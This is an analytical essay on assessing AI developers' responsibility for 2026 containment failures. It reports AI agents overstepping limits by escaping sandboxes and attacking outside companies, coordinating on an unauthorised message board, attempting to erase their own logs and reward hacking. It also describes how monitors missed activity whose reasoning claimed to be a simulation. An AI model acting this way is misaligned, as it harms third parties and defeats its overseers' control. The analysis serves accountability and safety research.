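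The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI had not put in place one of those safeguards, protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous". But the company said the safeguard applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy.

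In the column of the Preparedness Framework that explains the risk, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with long-range autonomy", undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. The next column lists what a High rating requires. Those requirements include misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and don't mention autonomy, so the Midas Project has the stronger argument on this point.

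Other passages help OpenAI. The entry for long-range autonomy in a separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High abilities in any category. One can read that as requiring the safeguards only when a model has both. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that might show a misaligned model could not cause severe harm.

The most natural reading of these passages together is probably that a lack of autonomy can satisfy the requirement but does not remove it. OpenAI would then have to present its evidence in a safeguards report, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, would have to find the evidence sufficient. The company told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that experts including this group had confirmed the result. It also admitted that it had no definitive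 test. OpenAI's position is respectable if a report making this case existed before the release, but not if the company worked out the argument only after somebody complained.

### Did the internal model require a halt?

In July, OpenAI's agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several specialists who thought the attack showed Critical ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. When asked about this directly, OpenAI didn't answer but promised a technical report.

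One of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had probably crossed the threshold. But he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been the most severe kind. The criterion also requires "many" systems, and breaking into one package server and one outside company is weak evidence that the models could break into many critical ones.

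The other way is to devise and carry out a novel attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal." This fits the July incident much better, and Johnston's doubt about severity doesn't apply to it. The agents were given a test to complete and worked out for themselves how to attack a company outside it. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But on the public facts, the case for Critical is strong enough that OpenAI should have explained its reasoning if it concluded otherwise.

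Even so, this doesn't show that OpenAI had a clear duty to stop before the attack. Its framework bases the rating on test results and "holistic judgment". The best evidence of what the model could do is the attack, so to judge the period before July, the investigator needs the test results OpenAI had at the time. The framework did require OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. After the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code. The pause was a serious step, but it doesn't show whether the company thought its framework required it.

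The High rating may matter more than the argument about Critical. By July, OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the company could no longer easily say that they lacked long-range autonomy. Even on the company's reading from February, a High model with that ability needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a deployment. The framework's list of requirements doesn't settle the point, but elsewhere the document covers "significant agents deployed only internally". If the company was running such agents in large numbers, it would have trouble explaining why their risks depended on whether it called the work a test.

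### Telling honest ambiguity from a convenient reading

Almost any rule about a new technology will be vague somewhere, so vague wording is little evidence of whether a firm acted in good faith. An investigator has to look at how the firm dealt with the vagueness.

How competent outsiders read the rule is evidence of whether it was clear, preferably if they read it before anyone had a stake in the answer. When OpenAI published the 2025 version of its framework, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "underspecified" and not much of a commitment. This supports the company's claim that the drafting was loose. But the same review praised the document for giving prominence to misalignment during internal deployment, without suggesting that those provisions applied only once a model became autonomous. Calvin, who read the documents after the dispute began, saw no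 ambiguity. He and Johnston each work for an advocacy group, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement from a rival developer's lawyers would.

Agreement among developers can also mislead, as AISI's reliance on common practice suggests. If every developer reads a rule in the same lax way, the rule may be unclear, or the developers may just share an interest in reading it that way. It helps to ask whether any of them adopted the stricter reading against its own interest.

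A firm that is honestly unsure what a statute means can ask the agency that administers it. Illinois has directed its agency to issue guidance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so a developer there will have less excuse for guessing. A developer that wrote the rule itself can instead clarify the wording before anything depends on it. OpenAI set out its reading of "in conjunction with" in the safety report for the same model that the reading excused. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have settled its meaning before the release. That seems right, since nothing prevented OpenAI from doing so.

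Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for treating safety frameworks the same way. But developers choose how much to promise in these frameworks, and if regulators hold every unclear phrase against them, they may promise less in the next version.

Internal documents are usually the best evidence. If a company's lawyers or safety staff wrote that the framework required a particular safeguard for a particular model, and the company later told the public that it did not, the claim that the rule was ambiguous is hard to believe. An investigator should look for documents that interpret the rule and be careful with those that set a higher standard. Many firms aim above the legal minimum to leave themselves a margin, and a regulator that treated this as an admission that the rule required more would encourage them to remove the margin.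 OpenAI has promised to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record of how the group read the rule in February.

How a firm resolves its doubts can also be revealing, if there are enough cases to compare. GPT-5.3-Codex provides two. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did and applied extra safeguards. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the safeguard was unnecessary. A firm that always chose the less burdensome reading would have decided the first question differently. The contrast still needs explaining, especially because the Frontier Governance Framework cites, as an example of OpenAI's caution, its practice of treating a threshold as met when it can't rule that out. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern,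 so an investigator should collect every such decision over a year or more, along with how burdensome the firm thought each alternative was at the time.

A claim of ambiguity also becomes less convincing over time. In February OpenAI could say that it had only just learned how others read its framework. If it still hadn't changed the wording by July, it had decided to keep the ambiguity. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with reasons, so a correction to the document that counts under the law should be public.

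## Second question: could the developer have prevented the failure?

A developer with a clear duty to contain its agents may still say it couldn't have done so. That can mean at least four things, some of which excuse the developer much more than others.

The strongest claim a developer can make is that nobody could have prevented the failure with what was known at the time. It might instead mean that only the best-equipped organisations could have prevented the failure, or that the developer could have done so with more time. The weakest claim is that the developer could have prevented the failure only by giving something up, such as computing power, speed or the accuracy of a test.

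A small testing firm may be excused for missing unknown flaws in its software because it has no advanced model of its own to search for them, but a leading developer seldom has that excuse. Anthropic has used its models to probe its own sandboxes for weaknesses since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, one of its earlier models. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in its package server in June and July, so the company had a model that could have found them first. Using a model to search for such flaws is itself risky, and Anthropic now advises its testing partners to do it without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

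Lack of time is harder to judge because developers usually set their own deadlines. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn, faster than its systems could check them. In April the company made time to check them by freezing all changes to the environments for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. When a developer says there was no time, an investigator should ask who set the deadline and what would have happened if it had moved.

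Some deadlines are outside the developer's control. On 19 July OpenAI's agents used a recently published flaw in Linux, the operating system on the machine beneath their sandbox. Unlike the flaws in the package server, this one was public, so OpenAI could have installed a fix if it had had enough time. An investigator would need to know how many days passed between the flaw's publication and the attack.

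If a firm could have prevented the harm by giving something up, it was able to prevent it in the ordinary sense. It may still have an excuse if the sacrifice would have been out of proportion to the danger it should have recognized. So it matters which precautions were available in 2026 and what a firm would have had to give up to take them.

### What a developer could build in 2026

A default-deny network blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Anthropic set up its computing clusters this way as part of a security drive that began in April, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet but could reach it indirectly through the package server, so the protection from a default-deny rule depends on which exceptions it allows.

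OpenAI closed this route quickly once it understood the danger. On 20 July, according to its technical report, it denied outgoing network access to everything running in its research sandboxes, moved the work into stronger sandboxes and cut off the package server. It could do this in a day because the technology already existed. The changes held up research, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The earlier, more open design was a trade-off, which makes this a poor example of an unavoidable failure.

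Layered isolation puts several independent barriers around an agent, which must break through all of them to get out. OpenAI now runs risky code in virtual machines (simulated computers) behind two separate sets of network controls. In its report, OpenAI lists isolation and limited permissions among the "core security fundamentals", so it can hardly call them new. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment.

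Layers matter because nobody can build complex software without unknown flaws. In early July, OpenAI's staff found that an intruder had taken control of the package server. They blocked the flaws they knew of and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again within two days. This is good evidence that OpenAI couldn't have made the server flawless, whatever it spent. But it could have arranged its network so that flaws in one shared program didn't give agents a way out to the internet.

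Real-time monitoring was also available. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding work, but it did not use those monitors on these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Within about a month of disclosing its first intrusions, it had built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large overhead, but it would not have made monitoring impossible.

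Other precautions needed little computing power and no research. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which contains 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI might have had reason to keep these tasks, since solving one would show that a new model had become more capable, but it could have given the agents a way to report that a task seemed impossible and stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task it had accidentally made impossible. The command to stop didn't work because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

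No developer had a model it could trust to behave well once the barriers failed. Anthropic writes that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as it later found. It has since built simulated hacking tests that can be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Anthropic's most worrying intrusion, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The true rates are probably lower, because the program that conducts the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. But even at a third of these rates, a developer could not rely on the models to behave well. Developers could have trained their models better, but they would still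 have needed containment.

Anthropic cannot claim inability in any of these senses for its own four intrusions. The company believes the intrusions would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, and closing an open connection takes very little time and no new technology. Its explanation has to be that it did not know the connection was open.

### Replaying the incidents

In a replay test, a developer runs a safeguard on the records of a past incident to see whether the safeguard would have caught it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results of such tests.

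OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. That would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face if someone had acted on the alarm, though possibly too late to stop the agents from regaining internet access on 8 July. On 27 June, a conventional security tool had already raised an alarm about ExploitGym agents, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's report, staff make the decision and the company is still building automatic shutdown. The monitoring would have prevented the breach only in combination with the rule on pausing, which OpenAI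 did not have in June.

OpenAI's other main result is that attacks fell a hundredfold with its public product's instructions and software in place. The company says the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may be the best case. A large test could also still include several attacks. If one run in ten would otherwise attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction leaves ten attacks in every ten thousand runs, and one may be enough to cause a failure. In July a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords or keys and posted them for other agents to use.

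Even so, this result is better evidence of what OpenAI could have done than the monitoring result is. The product's instructions existed before July and took almost no effort to add. Unlike the classifiers, they also don't forbid hacking outright, so agents might still have attempted the test. An investigator would want to know how much the instructions lowered the agents' scores. If the scores hardly fell, OpenAI gave up a large reduction in risk for slightly higher scores.

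OpenAI's auto-review feature has another model check risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI also tried this feature on some of the July records, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Anthropic replayed its first three incidents against a wider range of safeguards. It reports that its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably. Its product classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in each incident. Many of the flagged turns came before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

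The classifier result shows that a customer would struggle to repeat the attack through the public product, but not that Anthropic could have run the same test safely. These classifiers block almost any kind of hacking, and the instructions for the exercise were enough to set them off. They would have prevented the intrusions by making the test impossible, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests.

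Two other safeguards gave mixed results. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks each action an agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. The agent may then try something else. Offline monitoring uses a model to review the record of a run after it ends.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What offline monitoring would have caught |
|---|---|---|
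| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the worst of the three incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the model's instructions, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

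This matters for OpenAI as well, because its monitors also read agents' reasoning. Misconduct may have been easier to detect in July, when the agents often wrote openly that they were cheating or attacking a real company. A monitor that performs well on such reasoning could do much worse with an agent that has convinced itself that nothing is real.

Besides replaying fixed records, Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed what they saw. In about 69 per cent of reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company it had found. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data without altering anything. A forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The original instructions in Anthropic's incidents never told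 the model which systems it was allowed to attack, so for Opus 4.7, adding a sentence or two might have prevented much of the harm. Mythos 5 was harder to stop and backed down only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

The reruns also show that the percentage of actions blocked is different from the probability of preventing the harm, because an agent may try again after a block. After auto mode blocked Opus 4.7, the model generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. A record of the original run doesn't show what an agent would have done after a block, and Anthropic describes its own reruns after blocks as limited.

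Nearly all of these safeguards benefit from hindsight, because their designers knew what to look for. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour in old records. If the monitors it now runs on live tests include those improvements, its estimate of more than a day applies to what it could do in August. A fairer test of what it could have done in July would use the monitor then watching its coding agents, with the same alarm threshold.

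Replaying only the incident also can't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every action would pass the test, but staff would soon ignore its alerts. The replay should therefore mix the incident's records with those of thousands of harmless runs. The test also depends on complete records. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their own logs, though the company says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

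The companies produced the replay figures themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days on OpenAI's premises spent trying to understand how the agents behaved, which would have left little time to rerun OpenAI's monitors as well.

Both companies would like customers and regulators to believe that their present safeguards work, which is a reason to doubt a flattering result. But if most of a safeguard already existed before the incident, a developer that publishes a flattering replay is also admitting that it could have prevented the harm. This partly applies to OpenAI's finding about its monitors, since it was already running such monitors on other work. The finding is therefore more believable as evidence of what was feasible than as assurance about the next incident. Anthropic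 also gains some credibility from publishing that its offline monitor flagged only 1 per cent of the actions in its worst case.

### The option not to run the agent

A developer that truly could not contain an agent had another way to prevent the harm, which was not to run it. The argument has five premises:

1. The developer knew, or should have known, that it could not reliably contain the agent in the planned run.
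2. An escape could seriously harm outsiders who had not agreed to the risk.
3. The developer was free to cancel, postpone or shrink the run.
4. Doing so would have prevented the harm at a cost in proportion to the danger.
5. Anyone who knows, or should know, that they are exposing others to a serious risk, and could avoid it at a proportionate cost, is responsible for taking it.

The developer is therefore responsible for the risk, and its inability to contain the agent does not excuse the harm. This reasoning uses the distinction between acting and refraining that Chayes and Chayes drew for states.

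The argument applies only from the moment the developer learned of the limit or should have learned of it. A developer that knew of the limit and ran the agent anyway made a deliberate choice, and the failure starts to look like unwillingness. That choice may still have been reasonable if the burden of stopping would have been far out of proportion to the danger. A developer that should have known but didn't was careless, which is a different fault.

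Negligence law has long dealt with people who attempt things they aren't competent to do. In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case from 1971, a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, although she could not yet meet it. American courts apply a related rule, under which the attempt itself can be negligent if the person lacks the skill that a reasonable person would recognise it requires.

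Under this approach, a developer that runs a dangerous test would have to contain it as well as a competent developer would, even if its own staff were inexperienced. Most claims that a firm was less well equipped than its rivals would therefore not excuse it. The approach is less useful if no developer was competent, because the court then has no competent developer to use as a standard and must ask whether a reasonable one would have run the test. Finding a developer liable also does not establish why it failed. In the 1971 case, the learner had to pay even though Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought she was not morally at fault.

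A developer's best reply to the argument is often that it did not know it could not contain the agent. Anthropic believed that its environments had no internet connection, so it had no reason to think it was running an agent it could not contain. It should have checked, but failing to check is different from going ahead despite a known danger.

OpenAI can say that it had tested its sandbox and that nobody knew of the flaws its agents would use. But knowing that its agents could find new flaws faster than its staff could close them would have been enough to show that containment was unreliable, even if OpenAI could not predict the next flaw. By 5 July its responders had evidence that an intruder had taken control of the package server, and hacking tests restarted on 7 July with the known flaws blocked. How far this weakens OpenAI's defence depends on what the people who approved the restart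 understood.

Since July, no leading developer has been able to say it didn't know agents could escape. Axios reported on 1 September that AI companies can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments. At the end of that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again reached the internet when they were not supposed to. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes this as the first such case since the company took preventive measures.

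Developers also argue that the tests are themselves a safety measure, because they need the results to choose safeguards before release. This is a serious point. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it could hardly have learned without testing. It responded by requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also slowed the model's release.

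The need for testing does not justify every way of doing it. To find the limits of its agents' ability, OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents far more time to reason than its public products allow. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI could have started with shorter runs and allowed longer ones only once monitors were in place. Although it would have learned less at first, the shorter runs would still have been informative.

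Safety testing also explains only part of what happened. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the company did not need its test score to choose safeguards for the public, though it might still have wanted to know how dangerous the model was to use internally. The agents first accessed the internet without authorisation in May, during training, which is meant to make a model more capable.

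### What it cost to stop

Whether stopping would have been disproportionate is partly a factual question, and the pauses of 2026 offer some evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The pause covered only some aspects of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

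In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after finding that agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring.

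Anthropic paused hacking tests that outside groups were running on its unreleased models and, briefly, the tests it ran itself. Both had resumed by 31 August. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still awaiting a manual review at the end of August. Some researchers and the reassigned product engineers had already left their usual work for the security drive in the spring. Each team had to meet set conditions before its members could return.

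So a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and then restart it. But these pauses may not show how much an earlier one would have harmed the developer. They came after a public scandal, when customers and governments expected some sacrifice. The two companies also slowed down in the same weeks, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. A company that stopped alone, without an incident to justify it, might have lost more.

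An earlier pause could also have been much smaller. When OpenAI investigated the alarm of 19 July, it stopped ExploitGym first. On 7 July it only had to decide whether to restart its hacking tests or leave them off until it could monitor them. A developer that corrects a problem early can lose little work. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the behaviour had appeared.

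This makes it hard to argue that postponing one set of tests in early July would have been a disproportionate burden. It is easier to argue that about requiring a developer to stop training advanced models until somebody can guarantee containment, because that pause might never end, and how burdensome it would be would depend heavily on what other companies did.

Developers raise this point themselves when they say that rivals would go ahead anyway. Chen told *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI would not choose to fall far behind the most advanced AI. He argued that OpenAI's continued existence matters because the company cares deeply about alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic is also worried about a race in which companies compete by cutting precautions, and wants "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. Neither company can count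 on the US government to arrange one, since President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

If a competitor is about to train an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, one company's pause may do little to reduce the danger worldwide, and it gives the less careful company more influence. But the pause still prevents the harm the company's own agents would have done. If OpenAI had not run the ExploitGym test in July, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face during the test would not have happened, whatever other companies were doing. The reply is therefore a much stronger defence of continuing to compete than of running a particular test on a particular day.

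Any developer can also say that the world is safer with it in the lead, whether or not this is true. An investigator can instead check whether the developer tried to change the conditions it complains about before it had an incident to explain. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, some weeks before it discovered its first intrusions. This is evidence that its concern about the race was sincere, although it kept testing models in environments whose isolation nobody had verified. In any case, a developer that justifies its conduct by what its rivals would do is defending a decision to accept the risk, and is no longer claiming that it was unable to prevent the harm.

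## Third question: what did the developer know, and who inside it knew?

A developer can only have chosen to accept a risk if somebody there knew about it. This is hard to establish for a company, because its employees know different things. Suppose a junior engineer sees an agent contacting an outside server and mentions it to colleagues. The security team that could cut the connection never hears about it, and the executives who could cancel the test don't know that anyone is worried. OpenAI may have been in a similar position between late May and early July 2026.

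Lawyers use several tests to decide whether a company "knew" something, mostly to settle who should pay or be punished. An investigator looking for the cause needs to know why the warning led to no action. A company can therefore be liable for what it knew even if nobody in it made a choice.

### Whose knowledge counts

*Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2023) explains that under US federal law, a company can be criminally liable for an offence that any employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the company had forbidden it and had an effective programme to prevent it. Most American states and other countries require more, such as involvement by the board or senior management, or the lack of an effective programme.

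An investigator who treated knowledge in the same two ways would count what the engineer saw as the company's knowledge under the broad approach but not under the narrow one. Neither approach helps much in finding a cause. In a large company, somebody has worried about almost everything that could go wrong, so the broad approach makes nearly every failure look deliberate. The narrow approach favours executives who arrange not to hear bad news.

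American courts have sometimes gone further and added together what different employees know. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* describes a customer who withdrew large sums of cash 31 times in 1983 and 1984, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. One employee knew about the transactions but not about the duty to report them, while others knew about the duty. The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know". An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987. It also accepted that a company can act wilfully through flagrant indifference to its legal obligations.

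The doctrine of collective knowledge adds together what a company's employees each knew. It can show that the company had all the facts it needed, but not that anyone decided to ignore them, because each employee may have had only part of the information. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to accept collective knowledge as proof that a contractor, SAIC, had knowingly made false claims for government money. For an investigator looking for causes, it is a sign of organisational failure if nobody put the facts together until afterwards.

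Deliberate ignorance is closer to a choice. The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. One company in the case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI executive who strongly suspects that a test network is open and tells staff not to check it would meet both requirements. An executive who never wondered whether the network was open would not be deliberately ignorant.

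Self-deception is harder to classify. In *Cultures of Compliance* (2016), the legal scholar Donald Langevoort writes that managers and employees "often believe their own myths". In an essay for The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance*, he gives the example of Enron, where many people had come to see accounting standards as archaic, so getting round them seemed harmless or even good. A manager who has sincerely persuaded himself that agents can't escape does not believe that they probably will, so he is not deliberately ignorant in the Supreme Court's sense. But an investigator can still ask when he formed this belief and what evidence he had to dismiss to keep it.

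### Wilful and other violations in workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regularly has to judge whether a firm knew about a hazard. Its rules protect employees, so they would not cover an agent's attack on another company, but an investigator can borrow the criteria for judging knowledge from the agency's *Field Operations Manual*.

A violation is "serious" if there is a substantial probability that it could result in death or serious physical harm, and the employer knew of the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence. Inspectors can show that the employer could have known with evidence that the hazard was in plain view, had lasted more than a brief time, or would have been found in regular inspections. If the most likely injury is less severe, the violation is "other-than-serious". It is "repeated" if the employer already has a final citation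 for the same or a substantially similar hazard, generally from the past five years.

A wilful violation requires either intentional disregard or plain indifference. An employer shows intentional disregard if it knew of a requirement and of a condition that violated it, but did not correct the condition. An employer that knows what steps the standard requires but substitutes its own judgement meets this test, so a firm that breaks a rule out of principled disagreement acts wilfully.

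OSHA can find plain indifference without malice. It can do so when managers know of a requirement but make little or no effort to tell supervisors and workers about it, or when company officials know of a plainly obvious hazard and do little or nothing to prevent violations. An employer that has never heard of the legal requirement can also be plainly indifferent if it knows of a serious hazard and makes little or no effort to assess or correct it.

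Under two further rules, what a supervisor knows usually counts as what the employer knows, and a violation can be wilful if employees report a hazard and the employer makes no reasonable effort to verify or correct it. Under these rules, a developer could not use its chief executive's ignorance of a warning as an excuse if the head of its testing team had heard it.

A company can escape a finding of plain indifference with very little effort. A case against Dayton Tire, over the rules for cutting power to machines before anyone works on them, spent 12 years before the commission that reviews OSHA's citations. The commission found the violations wilful, but a federal appeals court disagreed. Fisher Phillips' *It took 12 years to determine that's not willful!* quotes the court's view that the safety manager could have done more but "did not do nothing", which was negligence at most. A developer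 could use the same defence by taking some small step after each warning. The law also doesn't define "willful", and courts interpret it in widely varying ways, according to EHS Today's *Don't Let OSHA Be Quick to Call You a Willful Violator*. An investigator of AI incidents should therefore use OSHA's criteria to decide what evidence to collect, but be slower to call a developer's conduct wilful.

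OSHA inspectors do not normally use a firm's voluntary safety audit as the basis for a wilful citation, but once the audit has found a hazard, the employer must promptly correct it and protect workers in the meantime. Langevoort notes that a company liable for whatever its employees did may be afraid to look for wrongdoing. A rule like OSHA's would let AI developers search old test records without every discovery being treated as proof of bad intent.

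### Could a warning have reached someone who would act?

US prosecutors have to judge a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions about the company's compliance programme, meaning its arrangements for preventing and detecting misconduct:

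1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with adequate resources and the power to function effectively?
3. Does it work in practice?

The guidance was still in use in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. It was written for crimes such as bribery and fraud, but many of its detailed questions would suit a containment failure.

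To assess design, prosecutors ask whether the people who approve or check things know when and how to escalate a concern. At an AI developer, an investigator would ask whether the engineer on call had instructions on which alerts to pass on and to whom. If the engineer had good instructions and still kept quiet, it would be harder to blame the developer's escalation process.

To assess good faith, prosecutors ask whether the company has denied its control staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They also compare the technology a company uses to find market opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. This comparison could reflect badly on a developer that gives its agents vast computing power but has only one person reading the alerts.

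Prosecutors judge whether a compliance programme worked in practice by looking for earlier chances to detect the misconduct and asking for the company's own analysis of why it missed them. They also ask whether objections from compliance staff ever stopped or changed a deal. If nobody at a developer has ever halted a test because of an alert, staff may lack real authority to halt tests, or no alert may have justified a halt. The investigator has to read some of the alerts to tell which.

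The U.S. Department of Justice says that misconduct does not by itself prove a compliance programme was ineffective. A programme that looks good doesn't prove much either. Langevoort warns that successful firms are usually good at managing impressions and that all major firms do something in the name of compliance. The department's guidance suggests testing a programme by tracking a report from start to finish. An investigator could choose ten old warnings at random and find out who read each one, how long that took and what they did. The sample would ideally include warnings about hazards that never caused an accident, because staff will have had less reason to reconstruct their memories of them.

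### Would a competent peer have done the same?

Once an investigator knows who received a warning, the substitution test can help decide whether to blame that person. The psychologist James Reason recommends the test in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) and credits it to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same field with comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, knowing only what people knew at the time. If not, blame is inappropriate. Reason adds that the investigator can also ask the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar.

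The substitution test is one step in a longer procedure, which the investigator applies separately to each unsafe act. The investigator first rules out sabotage, drug or alcohol use and knowing violations of workable safety rules, and then applies the test. If the person fails it, the investigator asks whether they were poorly trained, badly selected for the job or inexperienced. If so, the error was probably the system's fault, and if not, it may have been negligent.

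Reason illustrates this with the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. The technician failed the substitution test, because a properly trained one would have done the work differently. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately, and Reason considers him largely blameless. EPUT, an English health service trust, applies these ideas by asking whether peers would have behaved the same way, whether the person missed training that the peers received, and whether senior staff failed to provide the usual supervision. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, singling out the individual is unlikely to be appropriate.

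After a containment failure, the investigator could apply the test to the engineer who saw the traffic, the colleague who received the message and the manager who approved the run. If all three acted as competent peers would have and the agent still got out, the fault probably lies in how the company divided the work among them.

The test is less reliable when applied to a whole company. Another leading developer might well have made the same mistake, but this could be because the whole industry has poor habits. The choice of peers also matters when the test is applied to individuals, especially if the developer picks the peers from its own staff. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects more generally to the search for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He argues that culpability is not a fixed property of an act, and that who gets to draw the line matters most.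 This is a good reason to have outsiders choose the peers. It is a weaker objection to the factual part of the inquiry, because whether a message reached the manager doesn't depend on who is judging.

### How an anomaly becomes normal

Sometimes everyone has seen a warning but no longer treats it as one. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

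Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. Their design had not predicted any damage, but they studied it, concluded that the ring had a margin of safety and a second ring behind it, and kept flying. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

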